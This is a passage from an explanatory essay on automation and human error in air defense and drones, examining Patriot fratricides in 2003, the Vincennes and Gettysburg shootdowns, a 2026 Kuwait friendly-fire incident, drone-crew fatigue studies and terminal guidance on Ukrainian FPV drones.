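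Fixing any one of several causes outside Bainbridge's argument could alone have prevented a shootdown. The British board found that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have stopped both the classification and the shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put IFF first among the shortfalls it identified. The panel said the encrypted system had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that no one had fixed it.

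However, IFF might not have helped White. According to a May 2003 news report reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), Patriot did not check for an IFF signal from a target it had identified as a missile, because missiles have no transponders. This cannot have been true of every type of missile, since the battery did query the Tornado. If it was true of ballistic missiles, misclassifying an aircraft as one removed the check most likely to correct the error.

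The second shortfall the panel listed was poor situation awareness across the air defense network. Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". This was a failure of communications rather than automation, but it deprived crews of the outside evidence they needed to check the computer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was still responsible for catching errors, but had lost most of the means to do so.

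Only the third shortfall the panel identified concerned how people and automation worked together. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Hawley calls such shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when a system's parts can interact in many unexpected ways. In the Tornado case, for example, the British board listed eight kinds of contributory factors, several of which would have been harmless alone. The standby order before the Hornet's loss was a safety measure that added another interaction. It gave commanders a second look, but it also meant that an ordinary phrase, "bring your launchers to ready", had the effect of an order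 to fire.

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. White's father understood that the interceptors took less than ten seconds to arrive. If so, the director had about as long as a driver needs to regain awareness of a road to realize that the launch was unintended, decide that the target was doubtful and order an abort. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

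Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. This is almost literally true of the Hornet case, since nobody in the chain of command decided to fire at that moment. It is less certain for the Tornado, where the Patriot crew may have approved the shot. The battery that spared White's wingman is evidence against Hawley's conclusion as a general rule, since a crew with limited training can still contribute when it has a few more seconds and a reason to be suspicious.

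### Two out of eleven

Hawley wrote in 2007 that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, against friendly aircraft. He often uses this figure to summarize Patriot's record. His 2017 version, that two of 11 ballistic missile engagements were fratricides, has the right numbers but misdescribes the engagements, because the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were firing at an anti-radiation missile.

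Official counts support the figure of nine. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine intercepts in nine attempts. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. In April 2003 a Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriot had destroyed nine missiles and that crews had not fired at six others because of where they were going to land. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented a higher number of Iraqi launches, 23, but launches that Patriot did not fire at do not change the 11.

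Counting missiles fired instead of engagements gives a similar share. The White House's budget chief said that US forces fired 22 Patriots. Two went at the Hornet and one or two at the Tornado, so 14% to 18% of them were aimed at friends. (The Defense Science Board counts three fratricide incidents, because it includes an American F-16 that fired at a Patriot battery whose radar its pilot had mistaken for an enemy's. Nobody was hurt.)

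The 18% figure depends as much on the amount of air traffic as on the weapon's accuracy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), and Patriot shot down one aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. There were only nine ballistic missiles to engage. The table shows how many friendly aircraft a defense would shoot down on average over 41,000 sorties, and what share of its engagements would be mistakes if it also engaged nine missiles.

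| Friendly sorties mistakenly engaged | Expected shootdowns | Share of engagements that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

A defense that handled 99.99% of friendly flights correctly would have made more mistakes than Patriot did. For only one engagement in a hundred to be a mistake, the computer and crew together could be wrong about only one friendly flight in 450,000. If there had been 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, the 2003 error rate would have made only about 0.2% of engagements mistakes, although the same number of friendly aircrew would have died. The 18% figure is therefore not a sound basis for predicting Patriot's performance in another war.

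Two events are also too few to estimate the underlying rate well. If shootdowns happen independently, two are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 per campaign of this size, or roughly one per 170,000 flights to one per 5,700. Independence is doubtful, because units changed their procedures after the first shootdown and the change contributed to the second.

The 11 engagements also leave out every case in which a crew saw a false missile and did not fire. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks in the war. Some must have vanished by themselves or seemed to be heading for empty desert, but crews may have rejected many others. No one has published how many they rejected, so the two shootdowns cannot show how often Patriot crews failed to catch the computer's errors.

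Much of the explanation for the shootdowns also comes from one person, Hawley. He warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, led its research on the crews after 2003 and spent years promoting the resulting recommendations, so he had a professional stake in the conclusion that training and automation were to blame. The British board and the Defense Science Board support his account, since both had other concerns and still criticized how crews were trained to trust the system. Neither confirms his history of the 1980s and 1990s, for which he is the main public source.

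### What the Army changed

The Army's first measures, announced in December 2004, were satellite radio links and software to improve the classification and matching of tracks. The links would connect battalion command posts by voice and data with the headquarters that identifies targets and authorizes engagements. The British recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado and a check of each aircraft's IFF after takeoff. These measures address the causes that Bainbridge's argument does not cover, and they would probably have done more to protect the Tornado than any change at the console.

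The Army later replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the system engages a track only after an operator explicitly consents, so readying a launcher no longer causes it to fire. This prevents unintended launches like the tactical director's. It offers less protection against errors like the one in the Tornado shootdown, because a crew that sees what looks like an incoming missile, and has no other information, may well consent.

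Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had also added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now encouraged operators to question the computer's classifications. He thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system was not always right.

But courses were not much longer, and most of the new material was added to an old curriculum. The Army had not adopted the new training methods researchers recommended, and it still moved soldiers out of console jobs before they became proficient. His complaint about training has some outside support. Around 2010, the Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, concluded from a Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

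Hawley also reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for. He did not say how often. Testers can repeat a misclassification many times, with working recorders and no one in the aircraft, so publishing those results would reveal more about Patriot crews than another study of the two shootdowns.

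## Two shipboard shootdowns: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

In 2003 Patriot's computer misidentified friendly aircraft, and in the Hornet's case it also fired before anyone had decided to. Two American cruisers equipped with the Navy's Aegis combat system, USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg, have also fired on the wrong aircraft, but in both cases the captain made the decision to fire. Having a human decide was therefore not enough to prevent the mistake, and the two cases help show what else is needed.

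### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had data from working recorders, which the Hornet's investigators lacked, so it could compare what the crew said with what the ship's computers held at each second.

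An operator first labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing instructions to mark any track coming out of Iran that way. About three minutes after takeoff, the sailor in charge of identification announced that the track was an F-14, a type of fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas.

The evidence for an F-14 was a single IFF reply. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100. The sailor saw that code on a separate IFF display, which accepts replies only from a distance the operator selects. The setting did not follow the airliner, and he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Investigators thought he had picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually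 far. The main Aegis computer, which matches replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply for the airliner.

| | Recorded data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100; Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet, in one operator's recollection |
| Altitude at launch | About 13,000 feet, climbing | 6,000 to 8,000 feet; several said descending |
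| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Path | Inside its air corridor, 3 to 4 miles off the centerline | Veering toward another US ship |

For most of the flight, some of the crew had the right figures and were reading them out. In recordings of the ship's repeated warnings to the aircraft, they give its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. They broadcast the last of these warnings about two minutes before the launch.

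Once the airliner was within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer responsible for updating the air picture began reporting over an internal voice circuit that it was descending. The inquiry does not list that circuit among those the ship recorded, so the timing and wording of his reports depend on memory. The captain's main air-defense adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, which would have shown a climb. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

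Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Having decided that an F-14 was attacking, the petty officer may have unconsciously changed what he read to fit that belief. The inquiry also suggested a simpler explanation, that he or his listeners confused altitude with range, which was falling. Memory may have added errors afterward. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, as did several others. The inquiry traced his figure to 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling through that height.

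### Did the crew trust Aegis too much?

Writers on military automation often cite the Vincennes as an example of excessive trust. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, says that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew "trusted the Aegis targeting system too much" to challenge it.

The recorded data contradict most of this. People, not Aegis, identified the airliner as a fighter. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognize aircraft types. The computer had the correct altitude, but the crew did not check it. The inquiry concluded that a captain who had relied on the system's data alone "might not have engaged".

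The claim is more accurate about IFF. The sailor trusted a machine's reading without checking which aircraft it came from, and his colleagues trusted his announcement. Kania also blames a complicated interface, and the inquiry partly supports her. The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude as it changed. To see it, they had to look at a small readout, which the captain usually left to operators he thought read it better. The chairman recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

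Captain Will Rogers might still have fired on the airliner if he had been given the correct altitude. He also knew that the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for his ship and had not answered any warning, and he was in a gunfight with Iranian boats. The chairman thought the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The tapes cannot resolve this, partly because they did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers had selected on their displays.

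The US military was also investigating itself and a prized new weapon. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the tragedy would discredit Aegis. But evidence from another ship also supports the finding about altitude. The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, saw a climbing aircraft with a Mode III reply, and some of them took it for a civilian flight. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and his reasons included the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

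Excessive trust in automation is therefore a poor summary of the Vincennes shootdown, but other parts of Bainbridge's argument fit well. Aegis collected and tracked everything in range but left the crew the hardest task, judging what an ambiguous aircraft was and what its pilot intended. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. When an officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

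The tapes also recorded every button that the console operators pressed. The officer coordinating the ship's air defense kept pressing keys in the wrong order, and the computer kept prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator, who needed his authorization, pressed the button for the same request more than 20 times. The officer's mistakes did not prevent the launch. Bainbridge expected this clumsiness from people who seldom do a task by hand, but it is weak evidence of skill decay here. The officer was inexperienced and had learned the position only on the job, so he may never have been fluent.

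### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Navy released a redacted investigation in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and other news reports describe it in detail.

The Gettysburg commanded air defense for the Truman's strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with it. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the carrier's December 21 air strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. According to Air Force Times, the plan for defending the strike group that night did not reach every unit. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the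 strike aircraft to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones.

The ship's systems for recognizing friendly aircraft were also failing. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, had worked poorly for weeks and was out for about three hours that evening. IFF failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes not matching replies to tracks. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

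The watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were on their way back, according to The Washington Times (2025). The new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. People on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as unknown. The crew took them for cruise missiles.

The first jet was carrying fuel for other aircraft. Its crew watched the missile climb and turn toward them, and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the ship fired at the second jet, whose pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes after the first engagement report, the officer running the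 strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire.

That officer was in much the same position as an operator in automatic mode, but was supervising a crew. Supervisors can therefore be slow to veto people as well as computers.

### Silent failure or poor coordination?

Investigators concluded that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025).

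The watch did not know about the IFF fault, and an example with invented numbers shows why that mattered. Suppose that one in five tracks approaching the ship is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. If IFF works and misses only 2% of friendly jets, a track that gives no reply has about a 93% chance of being a missile. If IFF misses half of them, the chance falls to 33%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so operators who don't know about the fault can reasonably believe they are seeing a missile when the fault gives them good reason to look for other evidence.

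Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, but this one did not. According to Air Force Times, the investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This resembles automation bias, except that the crew relied more on the absence of an answer than on any answer the computer gave.

Several of the Gettysburg's operators told investigators that IFF had often gone wrong, and the strike group had left the problem essentially unaddressed. The handover at the change of watch failed, and the new watch began with a wrong picture of which instruments worked and which aircraft were still flying.

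The investigation also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is about to make a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, attributes the shootdown entirely to ordinary teamwork failures like this one. It lists too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion, and does not mention the equipment.

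That omission makes the summary misleading. The investigation counted the defective IFF and data links among the circumstances of the shootdown, and a Navy official told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. But if other ships had the same fault and did not shoot at their own jets, the fault alone does not fully explain the shootdown. Those ships may have had better-prepared crews, or may never have had to identify returning aircraft during an attack.

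Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a much less flattering account of the technology in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its findings. He says that one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage, and that another recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer adds that the Navy had delivered the software without telling the ship about faults that held up such messages.

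If the story about the button is true, it is the clearest case of silent failure in either shootdown, because the operator would have thought the captain knew. But Eyer does not name his sources, and the redacted investigation does not settle whether the story is true. Even in his version, a spoken warning might have stopped the shot.

The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, and probably should not be. Working IFF would probably have prevented the shootdown, and so would a watch team that knew IFF was broken. The crew had to compensate for unreliable aids, and they had little shared practice with the aircraft they were supposed to recognize. The published findings support Bainbridge's point that operators struggle to take over without an up-to-date picture of the situation. They don't address whether years of working with Aegis had eroded the crew's skills.

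### Do Aegis crews manage automation better than Patriot crews did?

There is good reason to expect Aegis crews to do better. They have finer control over the automation and more people watching the air picture, and a cruiser's captain is personally responsible for each shot. The Navy's record in these cases is better in the limited respect that neither cruiser fired because someone had misunderstood its mode, as happened with the Hornet.

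The Gettysburg shootdown shows that finer control and a human decision are not enough to prevent a mistaken shootdown. The crew's situation closely resembled that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Both crews lacked a working IFF reply, had poor information from other units, expected enemy missiles and mistook a returning jet for one. The Navy's mistake is harder to excuse in one way, because the Patriot crew had about a minute and no data link, while investigators thought the strike group had the information and the time to avoid the mistake.

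Better technology did not solve the problem either. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out soon after the shootdown that the Gettysburg had far more advanced sensors, networks and software than the Vincennes. A system that combines information from many sources can recognize more aircraft, but its crew also has more sources to keep track of, any of which may be stale or missing.

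The two shootdowns also call for opposite remedies. The Vincennes might not have shot down Flight 655 if its officers had trusted the computer more and their colleagues less. On the Gettysburg, the crew needed to distrust an unknown symbol and listen to people who knew that the jets were friendly. A general instruction to question the computer would have suited only the Gettysburg. Crews need to know which parts of the system are reliable at the moment, and for which tasks.

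None of this shows which service makes fewer mistakes per friendly flight. More than 30 US surface warships took part in the Navy's recent combat operations, and Air Force Times cites a count of over 200 attempted Houthi attacks on Navy forces by the time of the shootdown. The Gettysburg destroyed one friendly jet and Patriot destroyed two in 2003, but these figures are not comparable because the published accounts do not give the number of friendly flights within range of the warships, or the number that caused the crews any difficulty.

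### Three F-15s over Kuwait

People much closer to the target than an Aegis or Patriot crew also misidentify aircraft. On March 2, 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defenses shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members ejected safely.

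A day later, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, rather than the ground-launched missiles that "air defenses" suggests. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. The pilot said the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly code comes back, to identify the aircraft by eye. It was not clear whether the F-15s' transponders were on. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation, so the F/A-18's role was suspected but not officially confirmed at that point.

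If the suspicion is right, a person flew the aircraft, chose the targets and fired without an automatic mode. The pilot would still have used a radar and an IFF set, so some automation would have been involved. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects the incident to artificial intelligence and asks whether a crew, its software or both failed to recognize the American transponders. That question about the equipment is fair, but the early reports do not show that software chose the targets.

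Kuwait's forces had reason to be nervous because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. The crews of the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries were under similar strain. Fear of attack, a missing or misread IFF reply and poor coordination can lead to a mistaken shot with any kind of weapon, and they may explain much of what writers attribute to automation.

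### The missing comparison

To show that automation made crews perform worse, researchers would need to compare the number of mistaken shots per friendly aircraft encountered under automated fire and under human-controlled fire. Lists of accidents include the mistaken shots but not the total number of friendly aircraft encountered.

There are also too few accidents to show that one kind of weapon is safer than another. Suppose two kinds of weapon had encountered equal numbers of friendly aircraft and were equally safe, so that each accident was as likely to involve one as the other. The chance that three accidents would all involve the same kind is one in four. It would take six accidents for that chance to fall below the 5% that researchers usually require. The accidents also have to be independent, so the three F-15s would probably count as one accident, as would the Gettysburg's two missiles.

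Comparing even accurate rates could be misleading, because commanders do not choose modes at random. They use automatic fire when missiles are arriving fast and people have the least time to distinguish friend from enemy. Automatic mode could therefore have the worse record even if people would have done worse in the same attacks. A fair comparison would need cases with similar attacks, density of friendly traffic and condition of the IFF equipment.

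Most of the useful cases do not end in a shootdown. The public learned about the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted only because investigators were looking into the first. If navies and armies logged every time a crew designated a friendly aircraft as a target, including in exercises, they would have many more mistakes to compare and a record of how often someone noticed in time.

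## Field evidence from drone crews

Air defense crews seldom fire at anything, so much of what the public knows about their mistakes comes from a few accidents. Drone crews fly every day, and researchers can test them before and after an ordinary shift. However, automation leaves the crews of large and small drones with very different jobs. Software flies a large aircraft such as the Reaper for hours while its crew watches video, much as a Patriot crew watches its console on a quiet night. On a small attack drone, software typically steers only the last few hundred meters, and the pilot flies the rest by hand.

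### Long shifts in a ground station

In spring 2005, Air Force researchers tested 28 people operating the MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, over Iraq and Afghanistan from a base in Nevada. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) reports that the group's average response on a reaction-time test was 10.9% slower after a shift than before it. The slowest tenth of responses slowed by 17.8%. Responses slowed most on the night shift.

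The pilots also flew a simulated maneuver in which they had to change altitude, heading and airspeed at steady rates. After a shift, they controlled altitude slightly better than before and heading about as well, but their airspeed errors almost tripled. The Predator's display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but pilots had to work out the change in airspeed in their heads. Thompson and colleagues think this made airspeed more vulnerable to fatigue. If so, tired crews may do worst when they have to work out information that the display doesn't show.

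Of the 12 pilots, 92% rated themselves moderately to totally bored, compared with 62% of the 13 sensor operators. This difference fits Bainbridge's argument, because software had taken over much of the pilots' work while the sensor operators still had to aim the camera and search the picture. But in groups this small, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The pilots were also older and changed shifts every week, while the sensor operators changed every three months.

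People who found the work more boring reacted more slowly (a correlation of about 0.4), but they were already slower before the shift began and did not slow down more during it. Poor sleep might explain both the boredom and the slowness. About 54% of the group reported symptoms consistent with shift work sleep disorder, compared with 7% of crews on AWACS radar aircraft, who also had a heavy workload.

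The squadron then moved its pilots to a monthly rotation, which should have been less tiring. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 of its pilots and sensor operators in December 2006 for *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (2008) and found no less fatigue than the year before. About 40% said they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep in the ground station while operating an armed aircraft. The researchers blamed staffing more than the schedule, since the squadron had 6.8 crews per ground station and the Air Force required 12. The survey was voluntary, and people who wanted more colleagues had some reason to report being tired, though few would gain from admitting they might fall asleep at the controls.

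Reaper crews described similar problems a decade later. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) studied 72 pilots and sensor operators whose unit had gone from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts to keep up with its workload. Crew members rated their own performance at different points in a shift on a scale from −3 (their worst) to 3 (their best), with 0 as their average.

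| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Evening shift | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

These answers are self-assessments, and tired people can misjudge how well they are doing. Still, they suggest a slower decline than the vigilance decrement, which appears within the first half hour. About 62% of respondents said that fatigue affected how well they did their jobs. A larger Air Force survey covered more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots were under high stress, which the researchers linked more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat.

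Automation contributed to this problem indirectly. A Predator can stay in the air for more than 24 hours, and in 2005 the Pentagon described crew duty periods as "now irrelevant" to an aircraft's endurance, because a fresh crew could always take over. That is true only if there are enough crews. None of these studies compared crews who had more automation with crews who had less, so they are much better evidence about understaffed shift work than about Bainbridge's ironies. They are still relevant to takeover, because a crew that is half asleep when the software fails will respond badly, whatever the cause of its fatigue.

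### Landings and handovers

The clearest evidence that manual control is difficult comes from landings. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reviews US military mishaps for the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer with a hand controller like those hobbyists use. When the aircraft flew toward the pilot, steering it left moved it to the pilot's right. The Army's newer Shadow landed automatically.

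| Aircraft | Mishaps reviewed | Cause of landing mishaps | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | Pilot error | 7 (22%) |
| Pioneer | 239 | Pilot error | 46 (19%) |
| Shadow | 24 | Failure of the automatic landing system | 6 (25%) |

Automatic landing eliminated the outside pilot's errors, but failures of the landing system made up about as large a share of the Shadow's mishaps. These shares don't show which method was safer, because the risk per landing can't be calculated without the number of landings, and the Shadow's landing system was still new. The mishaps also aren't a test of skill decay, since the Hunter and Pioneer pilots routinely landed by hand and still found it hard.

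Handovers between ground stations caused fewer crashes, but those crashes fit Bainbridge's argument more closely. During one handover, a Predator crew did its checklist in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable, and the aircraft dived and crashed. In another case, a Shadow crew sent an engine-stop command to a damaged aircraft on the ground, but its broken antenna did not receive it. The crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The ground station's software had not received an acknowledgment of the engine-stop command, so it sent the command to the second aircraft, which crashed.

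The crew of the second Shadow could not have predicted what was about to happen from how the aircraft was flying. They needed to know what the ground station was still set to do, which the display did not show clearly. A crew change can create a similar problem, because the new people may be more alert but know less. The Gettysburg's new watch, for example, inherited an IFF fault that nobody had mentioned.

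Even a Predator pilot who knew what was wrong could be slow to take over from the autopilot. Williams cites an earlier Air Force review which found that moving the controls did not override it. Turning it off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds, and the head-up display did not show whether the autopilot was on. Practice could only partly make up for these interface faults.

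Software can also shift mistakes to long before the flight. Planners programmed entire missions, including taxiing, for Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft. A software bug set the taxi speed in one plan to 155 knots. Unaware of this, the crew told the aircraft to taxi after landing, and it ran off the runway at a turn.

More recent figures are consistent with skill decay. According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, human error accounted for 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019–2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. Flying hours fell, and less practice may have made crews worse. But human error's share would also rise if equipment failures became rarer, and a shortage of flying hours is not an effect of automation.

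### What final guidance takes over

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually carry a camera that shows the pilot the view ahead, so soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. Automatic final guidance keeps a drone on target if jamming cuts the radio link. The military news site Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range winged drones.

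Citing Le Monde, Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that the Ukrainian system TFL-1 steers a drone for the last 400 to 500 meters. In *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, Euromaidan Press describes a video showing what the pilot does before a drone takes over the steering. The drone loses its signal several times on the way, then displays a message that it is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. About six seconds later it locks on, the word "Aim" changes to "Attacking", and the drone flies itself to the target.

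The pilot still has to choose the target and get the drone close enough, through jamming and around terrain. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a similar wider pattern, in which AI helps with particular functions, such as navigation over the last stretch, but typically does not find, select and attack a target by itself. Russia's Tyuvik drones also home in on a target that an operator has chosen, according to their developers, cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

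Interceptor drones vary more. With some, the pilot confirms the target by eye and presses a button. The drone then steers itself, but the pilot can still control its thrust or detonate it. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Its operators would be supervisors, unlike the pilots of most attack drones.

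If the guidance loses its lock, the pilot may have to finish the attack by hand. At an assumed speed of 100 km an hour, a drone covers the last 400 to 500 meters in 14 to 18 seconds, so the pilot has at most that long. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot has no control. Manual skill in the last stretch is therefore useful only when the lock fails but the link survives, or when the drone has no guidance.

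### Hit rates and losses in Ukraine

The best-known figure for the benefit of final guidance comes from one brigade's preliminary data. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that the brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with a module that costs about $70. Both The Fourth Law, which makes the module, and a brigade that wants more modules benefit from this figure. If an attack drone costs $400, The Cipher Brief's low-end price, the brigade's cost per hit would fall from $2,000 to about $590.

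A fair test would install the module on randomly chosen drones and compare how often the same pilots hit similar targets with and without it, under similar jamming. Without such a test, the improvement might be due to the brigade giving the first modules to its best crews, or to jamming having eased. The improvement could be much smaller than fourfold and still justify a $70 part.

Pilots also describe attacks they could not have made by hand. One pilot in the Kharkiv region, with the call sign Mex, said his drone would "absolutely" not have reached an apparent tank about 20 km away without the guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report. Pilots know how difficult a flight was, but they are also more likely to remember successful attacks, and journalists are more likely to report them.

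Losses among drone operators are an important reason for automating more. According to The Cipher Brief, a Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in one week as a Russian drone unit called Rubicon hunted them. The figure comes from an extreme week in one unnamed brigade, and The Cipher Brief uses it to argue that Ukraine is being pushed toward autonomy. Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", first by letting them work from anywhere in the country.

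### Whether assisted pilots fly worse without help

If Bainbridge is right, pilots who learn on assisted drones will do worse when the assistance fails. This should apply to only part of an FPV pilot's job. FPV pilots fly by hand on every mission until the last few hundred meters, so they keep practicing launch, navigation and recovery from a weak signal. They also use up drones quickly and often learn within minutes whether an attack worked, whereas a Patriot crew may never find out. The skill most at risk is hitting a target by hand in the last seconds, especially a moving one. A recruit who always locks on at 400 meters may never learn it, which would be the generation problem rather than skill decay.

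The brigade's hit rates do not test this prediction, because they compare drones with and without guidance, not pilots with different training. Broader research on remote pilots is also of little help. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of studies on these pilots' performance and training, calls the skills they need "comparatively underexamined".

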